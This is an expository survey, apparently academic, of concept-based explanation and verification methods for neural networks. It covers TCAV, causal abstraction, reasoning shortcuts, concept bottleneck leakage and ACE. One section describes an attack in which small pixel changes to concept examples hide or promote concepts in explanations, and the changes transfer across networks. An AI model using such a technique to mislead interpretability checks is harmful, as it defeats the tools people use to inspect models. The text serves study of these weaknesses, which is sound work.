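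A user's choice of concept can produce a misleading explanation because pictures of a concept usually have other things in common. Suppose an embedding has three values, for "dog", "grass" and "sofa". In one dataset every dog is on grass, and those pictures have the embedding (1, 3, 0). In another every dog is on a sofa, and those pictures have the embedding (1, 0, 3). Pictures without a dog are at (0, 0, 0) in both. The two datasets give vectors for "dog" that point along (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3). Each vector perfectly separates the pictures with dogs from those without in its own dataset, but the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 1/10. If the score for "corn field" depends only on grass, "dog" gets a TCAV score of 1 with the first vector and 0 with the second.

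NetDissect, which names a neuron after the concept that best matches its activations, also gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on whether it used ADE20k or Pascal. Neuron 239 was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A neuron's score for the other dataset's concept was usually too low for NetDissect to accept that concept as a name, which suggests that most of these neurons weren't responding to both concepts.

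#### What careful sampling can fix

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, so that the explanation is less likely to be based on situations that were rare in training. This advice is hard to follow because few large datasets have concept labels. It also doesn't address the omission of a relevant concept, and can even make the omission harder to spot. In the watermark example, the problem is hidden in pictures from the training collection but would be obvious in photographs taken in the street.

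TCAV's usual safeguard, the comparison with random pictures, removes only concepts that score high by chance. The vector for dogs on grass would pass, because its effect on "corn field" is real and repeatable, even though grass causes it. The test also needs care with large vocabularies, because if a user tests 300 meaningless concepts and accepts a 5 per cent risk of error for each, about 15 will pass.

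### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the classes

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network recognises the bed and infers the bedroom from it. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether this is plausible by training linear detectors for the concepts on a ResNet18's embeddings. They used normalised average precision, which is high when a detector ranks pictures with the concept ahead of the rest, and which lets rare and common concepts be compared fairly. The median score was 7.6 per cent for the concepts in Broden, the collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, but 37.5 per cent for the scene classes. In a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3 per cent for the concepts and 65.9 per cent for the species.

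They also looked at the five most important concepts for each of ten randomly chosen scenes. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3 per cent, all five were harder:

| Concept | Normalised average precision |
|---|---|
| toilet | 39.9% |
| shower | 18.8% |
| countertop | 12.6% |
| bathtub | 11.1% |
| screen door | 9.6% |

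If a network can barely detect screen doors, it is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by them. More plausibly, screen doors and bathrooms tend to appear in the same photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. They consider this necessary for a correct explanation, but not sufficient.

The evidence is inconclusive, because a linear detector can miss a concept that the network encodes in a more complicated way, and scarce or poor labels can also lower the detector's score. The main results also used embeddings from a network trained on other pictures, although using embeddings from a scene network instead made no significant difference. Whatever the cause, a concept is a poor basis for an explanation if its detector is often wrong.

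### How many concepts people can use

A larger vocabulary leaves out fewer concepts, but people find long explanations hard to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people recruited online. Each person looked at ten pictures and marked which concepts from a list were present. The program used these answers to compute a score for each of four scenes. The last column below shows how often the highest-scoring scene was the one the network had chosen. A separate group saw example pictures of each scene instead of concepts and guessed which scene the network had chosen.

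| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people recognised | Median time per picture | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | not applicable | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

The researchers used only pictures for which the explanation agrees with the network, so if people had answered every question about the concepts correctly, every prediction would have been correct. The errors therefore came from people failing to recognise concepts such as those in the table above, and concepts were barely more useful than examples.

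People then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing how often each was correct. Most of them (82 per cent) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6 per cent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should have at most 32 concepts. This limit rests mostly on preference, since nobody did the task with more than 32 concepts and accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32. The methods they examined used far more, from 112 to 1,197 concepts.

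The limit applies to the concepts a person has to read, not to the whole vocabulary. Canizales and colleagues searched vocabularies of up to 300 concepts, but many of their explanations contained only one or two. But anyone checking whether the vocabulary is missing a concept has to read all of it.

### Altered examples

The examples that define a concept are also a target for manipulation. Brown and Kvinge, in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, changed explanations without touching the network or the pictures it was classifying. They changed only the concept examples. For each example x, their attack looks for a small change δ that minimises

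|encoder(x + δ) − μ|

where no pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 255. The vector μ is the average embedding of pictures that the attacker wants the examples to resemble. The altered pictures look almost the same to a person, but their embeddings move towards μ, and the concept vector fitted to them changes direction.

An attacker can alter a concept's example pictures to hide the concept or to promote it. To hide "scaly", Brown and Kvinge moved its examples towards the average of 1,000 unrelated pictures. The concept's importance for several kinds of snake then fell considerably, although the drop for green snakes was small at one layer. To promote "corgi", they moved pictures of corgis towards the texture "honeycombed". The concept "corgi" then scored higher for the class "honeycomb" at every layer they tested, and the same method worked for dumbbells and bubbly textures.

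An attacker doesn't need access to the network. Changes computed for one image classifier, InceptionV1, also hid the importance of stripes for recognizing zebras in two networks with different architectures. The same approach worked against a method that draws pictures of what a neuron responds to.

Brown and Kvinge repeated each measurement with 70 sets of random comparison pictures, and the attacks still worked. The altered examples consistently produce a vector that points towards something other than the intended concept, so significance tests offer little protection. Testing the detector on new pictures from another source would be a better precaution. A detector trained on corgi pictures altered to resemble honeycombs would probably miss ordinary corgis.

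Concept examples can produce a misleading explanation even when nobody intends them to. Brown and Kvinge found that random noise in the examples also changed the TCAV scores. They suspect that ordinary differences between the examples and the training pictures could have a similar effect.

### Concepts that are present but not used

Even an accurate detector shows only that the embedding contains information about a concept. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be capable of being wrong about the property. A detector's accuracy is evidence only for the first condition.

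Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, illustrate the gap with a thought experiment in which they add one neuron to a language model. The neuron equals −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine, and it has no outgoing connections. It therefore can't affect the model's outputs, but a detector can read the subject's gender from it without error. Sutter and colleagues think that trained models, though they have no such artificial neurons, often contain directions that separate inputs by a property irrelevant to the task.

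One way to test whether a network uses a piece of information is to remove it and see whether the output changes. In the thought experiment, setting the neuron to zero changes nothing. TCAV would also give the right answer if the concept vector pointed exactly along the neuron, because no class score changes in that direction. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted their linear models only to labels and outputs, not to the network's internals. Those models therefore can't distinguish a concept that the network uses from one that merely accompanies its outputs.

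Other parts of a network may compensate when a concept is removed, so a small effect doesn't prove that the network normally ignores that concept. Removing one concept can also change others, as in the example of "red" and "octagonal".

### Maps that can find any concept

A more demanding test edits a concept and checks whether the output changes in the right way. This is the idea behind causal abstraction, a framework for deciding whether a network implements a given algorithm. The user writes down an algorithm with an intermediate variable, which plays the role of a concept. The test then goes as follows:

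1. Run the network on two inputs, the base and the source, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Apply a reversible function φ, called the alignment map, which rewrites the activations as a new list of values.
3. In the base's list, replace the value assigned to the concept with the one from the source.
4. Undo φ and run the rest of the network.
5. Compare the output with what the algorithm returns after the same replacement.

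Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two agree. A training procedure adjusts φ to maximize it. The user decides how complicated φ may be.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes meaningless if φ can be any reversible function. For any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions, some φ gives perfect agreement:

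- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital pictures.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order, and at least one spare neuron per layer.
- The network solves the task, so its normal outputs match the algorithm's.

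The proof works roughly because the activations identify the input, so the map φ can compute the algorithm's variable for each input and put it in one place. When a replacement creates a new combination of values, the inverse of φ can map it to activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, which Sutter and colleagues describe as a form of extreme overfitting.

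#### Perfect scores for untrained networks

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues (2025) therefore trained alignment maps for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. In one yes-or-no task, the network is given two pairs of vectors, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. With the most complicated maps, an untrained network reached more than 80 per cent agreement on this task.

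They got even higher scores with Pythia, a family of language models. Given a text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the giver was named first or second. Of the four sizes tested, only the two largest models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learn this task. But complicated maps reached perfect agreement for untrained models of every size. These models don't meet the theorem's last assumption, so the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

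The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. A complicated map showed nearly perfect agreement throughout training, even at the start. With a linear map, agreement rose roughly in step with the model's performance and was nearly perfect only at the end.

#### Testing on new kinds of input

One response is to test the map on inputs that differ from its training examples. When Sutter and colleagues (2025) used different names for training and testing, agreement fell sharply. The usual test on held-out sentences had not revealed this weakness because those sentences used the same names as the training examples.

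Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and agree that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. They object that this does not make the algorithm a good explanation, because a good explanation should predict what the network does in new situations. They give the example of a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike in the same way. If the child uses the general rule, the ability should carry over to arrows. A map that has memorised combinations of names does not support such a prediction.

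#### Restricting the map to linear functions

Another reply is to allow only linear maps, which can't simply look up each input. This restriction blocks the construction in the theorem, and most research on language models uses it. But a linear map may miss a concept that the network stores in another form, such as the days of the week, which some models place around a circle. A more complicated map may find concepts that aren't in the network. Sutter and colleagues (2025) call this trade-off the non-linear representation dilemma.

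Linear maps can also invent concepts. Consider again the language model with the extra gender neuron, whose value is g. Suppose another value, n, controls the verb, so that the model writes "are" if n is positive and "is" if it is negative. For "the man", (g, n) is (−1, −0.5), and for "the woman" it is (1, −0.5), so both get "is". A linear map rewrites the two values as

u = g + n and v = g − n

For "the man", u is −1.5 and v is −0.5. For "the woman", u is 0.5. If you replace the man's u with the woman's and undo the map, n becomes (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5, so the model writes "are". The edit makes it seem that feminine subjects take plural verbs, although the model never uses g. Sutter and colleagues (2026) call such a result a parasite feature. The map combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output.

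They found the same false rule about gender and verbs in Pythia-1b, a real language model. Their map rotates the activations and then applies a further linear step to only two of the resulting values. They also proved that suitable linear maps exist whenever the two directions exist and the inputs are separated clearly enough. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough.

Addition in Llama-3.1-8B is a more worrying case, because researchers had seriously proposed that the model uses a "carry the one" variable. In 27 + 64, the units add up to more than 9, so there is a carry, while in 18 + 11 there is none. If an edit successfully replaces the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, the model's answer changes from 91 to 81. The map made such edits work, which looks like good evidence for the variable, but the model seems able to add without the two dimensions that the map used. When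 Sutter and colleagues (2026) removed them, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. The model may still represent the carry somewhere else.

Checking where the unedited inputs lie can help distinguish a genuine feature from a false one. The number of the subject is a genuine feature, and singular and plural subjects already lie in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. Under the false gender rule, masculine and feminine subjects are clearly separated, but both lie where the edit has no effect on the verb, and only the edit moves them out.

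### Testing a label with new pictures

A concept's label can also be tested from outside the network, by creating pictures that fit the label. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this for single neurons in image classifiers. They collect the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly, group similar ones and use CLIP to choose labels from a list. An image generator then produces new pictures for each label. The label's score is the share of new pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99 per cent of the original pictures.

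Two labels for one neuron in a ResNet-18 both came from pictures that strongly activated it, but "curly dense coat" scored 0.98 and "small round beards" scored 0.26. For a ResNet-50, the average score was 86 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the best earlier method. Part of this lead comes from discarding labels with below-average scores before computing the final average. Without the verification step, the average was 73 per cent.

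This test catches labels that fit the probe dataset only by accident, because the new pictures don't come from that dataset. But its results depend on the generator. For a network trained on satellite pictures, the average score was 75 per cent, and the generated pictures looked quite different from real ones. A generator that adds ships when prompted for the sea could also make the test confirm the wrong label.

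A high score shows that the concept activates the neuron, but it doesn't show that the network uses the neuron. Ji and colleagues tested whether a ResNet-50 used a neuron that responds to cats' eyes by switching it off, and accuracy fell mainly for cats and related animals. The method can still miss relevant concepts because it takes every label from a fixed list, such as 3,000 common words. If "watermark" is not on the list, a neuron that detects watermarks will get a wrong label or none.

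## What has been established when a property is proved in terms of concepts?

A proof of the braking rule shows only that the driving network f outputs "decelerate" whenever the detector finds a stop sign. What the proof implies for real signs depends on how often the detector is wrong.

### From the detector to the road

Suppose somebody labels every camera frame from a long drive by hand. The dangerous frames are those that show a stop sign and on which f doesn't output "decelerate". On some of them the detector fires, so they belong to the frames where the detector fires and the car doesn't brake. On the others the detector is silent, so they belong to the frames with a sign that the detector misses. This gives a bound:

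P(sign and no braking) ≤ P(detector fires and no braking) + P(sign and detector silent)

If a proof of the rule covers every picture the camera can take, the first term is zero. The proof doesn't change the second term.

For example, suppose 2 per cent of frames show a stop sign and the detector misses 0.5 per cent of those. The second term is 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001, so the car may fail to brake for a sign in up to 1 frame in 10,000, despite the proof. At 30 frames per second, 10,000 frames take about five and a half minutes. One missed frame hardly matters if the detector fires on the next, but if a sign is half covered in snow, the detector may miss it in every frame until the car has passed.

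If the detector never fired, the rule would be true for any f, and the second term would be the full 2 per cent. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in training, where a model can satisfy the rule "P implies Q" by never outputting P. A car that always brakes also satisfies the rule, so a useful specification needs a second rule about when not to brake.

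### Errors that the detector and the network share

The bound describes the worst case, in which f fails at every sign that the detector misses. Let q be the share of those missed signs at which f fails too. With a complete proof, the risk is exactly

P(sign and no braking) = P(sign and detector silent) × q

If f brakes at 99 per cent of the signs the detector misses, q is 0.01 and the risk falls from 1 frame in 10,000 to 1 in a million. If both networks fail on the same signs, q is close to 1 and the risk stays near 1 in 10,000.

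If the proof is complete, f brakes whenever the detector fires, so every sign that f misses is also one that the detector misses. Unless f never fails, the errors are therefore not independent, and f fails more often at the detector's misses than at signs in general. An engineer can hope at most that signs are hard for the two networks for different reasons, which keeps q small.

A detector that takes f's own embedding as input is a poor choice in this respect. If the encoder maps a snow-covered sign and a plain snowdrift to the same embedding, no function of the embedding can tell them apart. A detector that correctly reports no sign for the snowdrift will also report none for the sign, and a head that outputs "drive on" for the snowdrift will do the same for the sign, so q is 1 for such pictures. A separate network avoids this, but it may still miss the same signs if it was trained on the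 same pictures, for instance because none of them showed a sign at night. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training the detector on different data.

Their advice probably makes the proof harder. The rule is easiest to prove for a detector that fires exactly when f brakes, because the rule is then true by definition, but the second term is then f's own rate of missed signs. The more the detector differs from f, the more likely it is that some picture, perhaps one that looks like noise, disproves the rule by making the detector fire without making f brake.

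### Measuring what the proof leaves open

Without a definition of a stop sign, nobody can prove that the second term is small, so engineers have to estimate it from labelled pictures. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the detector misses at most 0.5 per cent of signs, they need about 600 independent pictures of signs with no misses, because 0.995⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Estimating q takes far more data. In the example, 100,000 frames would include about 2,000 with a sign, and the detector would miss only about ten of those signs.

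The estimate also holds only for the conditions in which the pictures were taken. If the detector misses 10 per cent of signs in a snowy region, the second term rises to 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 1 frame in 500, although the proof is still valid.

The same labelled pictures would show directly how often f fails to brake at signs, without a detector or a proof. But the proof lets engineers use one measurement of the detector for many networks. If a company retrains f every week, each version needs a new proof but no new labelled pictures. The rule also still holds when conditions change, so only the detector needs another test. Finally, the proof covers rare pictures on which the detector fires, which a test with a few thousand pictures may miss.

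### Concepts with the wrong meaning

The detector considered so far is wrong only occasionally, but a concept can also have the wrong meaning altogether. This can happen in neuro-symbolic models, in which a network outputs concepts and fixed rules compute the answer from them. The training data usually label only the answers, because labelling the concepts is expensive.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give the example of a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The network can learn to represent pedestrians as red lights:

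| What the picture shows | Intended concepts | Learned concepts | Answer in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | red light | red light | stop |
| Pedestrian | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| Both | both | red light | stop |
| Neither | neither | neither | go |

The model gets every training answer right, so training doesn't correct its concepts. Suppose developers then reuse those concepts in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. When somebody crosses the road, "red light" is on and "pedestrian" is off, so the ambulance drives on. Marconato and colleagues call it a reasoning shortcut when a model predicts the training answers as well as any model could, but its concepts don't match the true ones.

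A proof would not reveal the problem, because the rule "if 'pedestrian' is on, the ambulance stops" holds for every combination of concepts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, warn that such verification is untrustworthy when concepts have the wrong meaning. Here the detector misses every pedestrian, so the second term of the bound equals the share of frames that show one. Testing the concept on labelled pictures would immediately expose this error, which tests of the car's answers would miss.

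Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, describe an even simpler case. A network receives three pictures of handwritten digits and is trained only to make the first two digits add up to the third. Reading every digit as 0 satisfies this, since 0 + 0 = 0. Marra and colleagues conclude that the same symbols must have compatible meanings in the model and the specification. Otherwise a model may provably satisfy the specification without doing what the user wanted.

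#### How many wrong meanings fit the rules

More data doesn't always rule out shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues (2023) count shortcuts by considering every way to map each true combination of concepts to itself or another, and keeping the mappings that always lead to the right answer. Of the four true combinations in the car example, "neither" must map to itself, because no other combination leads to "go". Each of the other three can map to any of those three, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings. One is the intended meaning and the other 26 are shortcuts, even if the training data include every combination.

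Fewer meanings are possible if the network's design lets each concept depend only on its own true counterpart. In the car example, this leaves only the intended meaning, provided the data are varied enough. If every training picture with a red light also showed a pedestrian, the concept "red light" could always stay off without causing a wrong answer in training.

Marconato and colleagues tested three training methods on two simple tasks whose data included every combination. Between 83 and 100 per cent of the models that had learned the task used shortcuts, but none did when the design kept the concepts separate in this way. On a task whose data had fewer combinations, keeping the concepts separate did not prevent shortcuts. One method had an F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, of 99.5 out of 100 for adding digits and 0.0 for recognizing them. When the same method learned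 to both add and multiply, its score for recognizing digits rose to 99.8, because few wrong meanings satisfy both rules.

Another experiment used real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. The model scored 71.4 on actions but only 39.4 on concepts. Adding concept labels to training raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2.

### When the rules fix the meaning

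Before training a model, developers can check whether the rules allow shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats this as a problem of assigning labels to several kinds of picture, with as many labels as kinds. The rules restrict which kind can have which label, and they fix the intended meaning if exactly one assignment satisfies them all.

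In one example, pictures of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 must each be given one of the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3, with no label used twice. The labels for 0 and 3 must add up to 3, and so must the labels for 1 and 2. The intended assignment satisfies these rules, but so do seven others, such as the one that swaps 1 and 2.

If the rules still hold after two labels are swapped, there is a shortcut, but there can be one even when no swap works. Suppose there are three kinds of picture, and each label must be one higher than the previous one, with 0 following 2. The assignments (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all satisfy this, yet no swap of two labels turns one into another. A simple traffic light has the same structure. If the only rules are that green follows red, amber follows green and red follows amber, they still hold for a network that labels red as green, green as amber and amber as red.

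Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether only one assignment is valid is coNP-complete. A single alternative assignment is enough to show that a shortcut exists and can be checked quickly, but no known method can always rule out alternatives quickly. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which is thought to be harder still, and finding the smallest repair from a list of possible extra rules is NP-hard.

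Providing a few concept labels may take less work. In the example with eight valid assignments, correctly labelling two kinds of picture, such as 0 and 1, is enough to identify the intended assignment. If there are r possible labels and k shortcuts, a developer needs at least logᵣ(k + 1) correct labels. Labelling every kind of picture on which the valid assignments disagree is always enough. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled picture per digit to separate the intended meaning from the shortcuts.

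The analysis mainly covers assignments in which no two kinds of picture share a label, but a trained network may give two kinds the same label. Another example in the paper has five labels and the rules 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Only the intended assignment satisfies these rules if every digit must have a different label. If labels may repeat, a network could also read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Requiring different labels also excludes the network that reads every digit as 0.

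Takemura and colleagues group shortcuts that differ only by a consistent relabelling, but Xu (2026) points out in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* that their definition assumes all concepts take values from the same set. In their four more realistic benchmarks, the concepts are of different kinds, such as colours and shapes, so the definition doesn't apply as stated. Xu tried the most direct workaround on one benchmark, and it left 91 per cent of the pairs of valid assignments unexplained. A corrected definition explained all of them.

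Xu also trained models on digit arithmetic and found 94 cases in which the answer was right but the digits were wrong. In all of them, the product was 0. If one factor is 0, the product is 0 whatever the other factor is, so the other digit can't be inferred from the answer. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, all the shortcuts occurred with 7 instead.

### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

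The most direct way to give concepts the right meaning is to label them during training. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses such labels to train a network that first computes concept values from a picture, then computes the answer from those values alone. A model for knee X-rays used ten concepts, such as bone spurs, and graded arthritis slightly more accurately than an ordinary network. In identifying 200 species of birds, the best version, which used 112 attributes as concepts, had an error rate of 19.9 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network.

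Such a model seems well suited to verification because its second step can be very small. With ten yes-or-no concepts, a computer can check a rule about the answer for all 1,024 combinations. The usefulness of this check still depends on the first step. Koh and colleagues warn that a model can score well on concepts by using spurious correlations if the test pictures contain the same correlations.

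Leakage is a different problem, in which a concept's value carries information beyond the concept itself. This is possible because most models use soft values, which can be any number between 0 and 1, instead of hard values of 0 or 1. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They used two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", to tell odd digits from even ones in pictures that included no 4s or 5s. The true concept values were always 0, so they couldn't help, and guessing would be right half the time. But a second network that received only the soft values was right 69 per cent of the time.

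The soft values depend on how closely a picture resembles a 4 or a 5, and that resemblance varies among the other digits. The first network learned its concepts before the task was introduced, so training both steps together did not cause the leak. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy above the best that the true concepts allow, which is 19 percentage points here.

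Mahinpei and colleagues also compared hard and soft values for meaningless concepts. They divided the pictures of four digits at random, according to a weighted sum of the pixels, and again tried to tell odd from even:

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Soft values carried more information every time, but hard values also did much better than guessing. Later publications report this inconsistently. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, write that Mahinpei and colleagues found more leakage with hard values, which is the reverse of their results. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) says that hard values prevent leakage. Whether they do depends partly on the definition of leakage.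 If it means information beyond the true concept labels, correct hard values can't leak, but incorrect ones can, since a network's mistakes may be related to the answer.

Leakage gets worse when the vocabulary lacks a concept that the task needs. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of the numbers. The answer depends on the third number whenever exactly one of those two is positive, so the two concepts alone allow at most 75 per cent accuracy. The model's accuracy was above 90 per cent because its soft values also carried information about the third number.

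Leakage doesn't invalidate a proof that covers all soft values. If the second step brakes whenever the value for "stop sign" is above 0.5, whatever the other values are, the rule holds with or without leakage. But checking the 1,024 hard combinations doesn't cover a value such as 0.3. Even a proof that covers all soft values doesn't show that the car brakes because of the sign, since the value may reflect something else in the picture. Leakage is therefore a bigger problem when the rule is used as an explanation than when it is used as a specification.

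*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful. Real vocabularies are nearly always incomplete, and a model restricted to them can lose a lot of accuracy. For example, a model without the concept "scales" will have trouble recognizing reptiles. If developers train the model to give the right answer when a user corrects its concepts, the corrections can work despite the leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users can't fully reconstruct such a model's reasoning, but points out that the same is true of any model with an incomplete vocabulary.

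A low leakage score does not prove that an explanation is good either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, and the one with almost no measured leakage computes its answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

### Every proof is relative to a specification

These problems don't make a proof about concepts invalid. Marra and colleagues describe formal guarantees as relative to a specification, and this applies to proofs about pixels too. Local robustness, for instance, depends on a radius that somebody chose. Concepts at least make the assumption explicit, and if a company publishes its stop sign detector, anyone can look for stop signs it misses.

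This defence is logically sound, but the two kinds of specification are not equally easy to inspect. A radius is a single number, and a person can look at pictures near its limit. A detector may have millions of weights, and a reader of the rule sees only the detector's name. In the ambulance example, the word "pedestrian" makes a useless rule look right. Stating the concepts openly therefore helps only if the detector is available and others have labelled pictures to test it on, preferably from places and seasons that its developers did not cover. A simple test on a few hundred pictures of pedestrians with no red light in view would be enough to expose the shortcut in the ambulance example.

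## Can the concepts be taken from the model instead of the user?

The ambulance's developers chose the word "pedestrian" before they trained the network. Researchers can instead look for recurring patterns inside a trained network and then ask what they stand for. This can reveal causes of the network's output that no user would have named, such as the jerseys in pictures of basketball. But the requirements are still about stop signs and pedestrians, so somebody has to match the patterns to those words.

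### Clustering pieces of pictures

The method that found the jerseys is called ACE, short for Automated Concept-based Explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues apply it to one class at a time:

1. Take 50 training pictures of the class and cut each one into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures.
2. Resize every segment to the size that the network accepts, run it through the network and record the activations at a late layer.
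3. Group the segments into 25 clusters by the distance between their activations, and keep the 40 segments closest to the centre of each cluster.
4. Drop clusters that have very few members or come from only a few pictures.
5. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its segments as the examples of the concept.

This gives 7,250 segments per class with no manual labelling. The clusters are easy to recognise. When 30 people had to pick the odd one out of six pictures, they were right 99 per cent of the time for ACE's clusters and 97 per cent for hand-labelled concepts.

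People found it harder to name the clusters. When they were asked to describe a cluster in one word, on average only 56 per cent chose the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". The choice of word matters, as it does with a highlighted patch of pixels, because an image of a person walking away from the camera doesn't show a face.

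ACE's settings also limit which concepts it can find. Step 4 deliberately removes rare patterns, and a cause that isn't a patch of the picture, such as overall brightness, never becomes a segment. A watermark in a corner might share a segment with a piece of sky. The method can also split one concept into several. For one class it returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts with similar scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network treats them differently.

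### Do the discovered concepts account for the output?

To test whether the clusters mattered, Ghorbani and colleagues removed the five most important concepts from pictures that the network had classified correctly. The network then misclassified more than 80 per cent of them. Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja (2025), in *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*, object to such tests because it is unclear how to delete one concept without affecting others, and because the edited picture or embedding may be unlike anything the network normally receives.

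They propose to rebuild the network's output from the explanation alone and measure the difference. The function that does this is called a surrogate. For class i it computes the score

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ Σⱼ sᵢₖⱼ (hⱼ · vᵢₖ)

Here hⱼ is the embedding of the patch at location j, and vᵢₖ is the k-th concept vector for the class. The number αᵢₖ is the concept's importance. The weights sᵢₖⱼ describe where in the picture the concept counts, and for each concept they add up to 1.

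Suppose "sky" has an importance of 2, and its strength in a picture is 3 at the top and 1 at the bottom. If only the top counts, "sky" adds 6 to the score, but turning the picture upside down reduces that to 2. If the score uses the average of the two locations, "sky" adds 4 either way. An explanation that ignores location therefore can't reproduce a network that gives a higher score when the sky is at the top.

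The surrogate has the same form as a network's final linear layer and contains nothing beyond the explanation. Some earlier tests trained an extra network to map the concepts to the output. One such test still reported errors when Kumar and colleagues gave it a perfect explanation.

They compare the network's and the surrogate's outputs over all classes, first using the raw scores and then the probabilities computed from them. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the network gives three classes 70, 20 and 10 per cent and the surrogate gives them 50, 40 and 10, the error is 20 per cent, because the surrogate would have to move that much probability from the second class to the first to match the network.

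The test network was a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs of objects into about a hundred classes. Each method supplied 49 concept vectors per class. The table shows the probability error with the concepts as each method found them, after Kumar and colleagues fitted better importances to the same vectors, and after they fitted both better importances and better locations.

| Method | As found | Importances fitted | Importances and locations fitted |
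|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering (K-means) | 12.0% | 53.4% | 20.3% |
| Principal component analysis | 87.9% | 21.6% | 5.5% |
| ICE | 97.7% | 30.8% | 12.1% |
| CRAFT | 79.9% | 42.0% | 20.3% |
| ConceptSHAP | 87.0% | 63.1% | 42.6% |
| Vectors fitted as well | n/a | 12.3% | 2.3% |

The first column is a harsh test, since most of these methods were never designed to reproduce scores. The other columns are fairer, and they still don't favour the specialised methods. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique that finds the directions in which data vary most, did better than ICE, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP, all published as ways to find concepts. (Clustering gets worse in the second column because the fitting minimised the error in the raw scores, which did fall.)

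The last row is Kumar and colleagues' own method, which chooses the concept vectors themselves to match the network's output. It also matched the network more closely than earlier methods on unfamiliar pictures. On small greyscale pictures of clothing, its surrogate chose the same class as the network 98 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the best earlier method. But small deliberate changes to the pictures raised the new method's probability error from 0.9 to 38.8 per cent, and ICE's from 9.5 to 72.7 per cent.

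A low error doesn't make the concepts useful. To study locations, Kumar and colleagues removed a step that averages over the whole picture before the final layer. Most current networks keep that step, and for those their method can reproduce the output perfectly, because such a network computes each class score from a single direction in the embedding space. The explanation "The network outputs 'dog' because the dog direction is strong" would be completely faithful but unhelpful. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether their concepts are harder for people to interpret.

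### Sparse autoencoders

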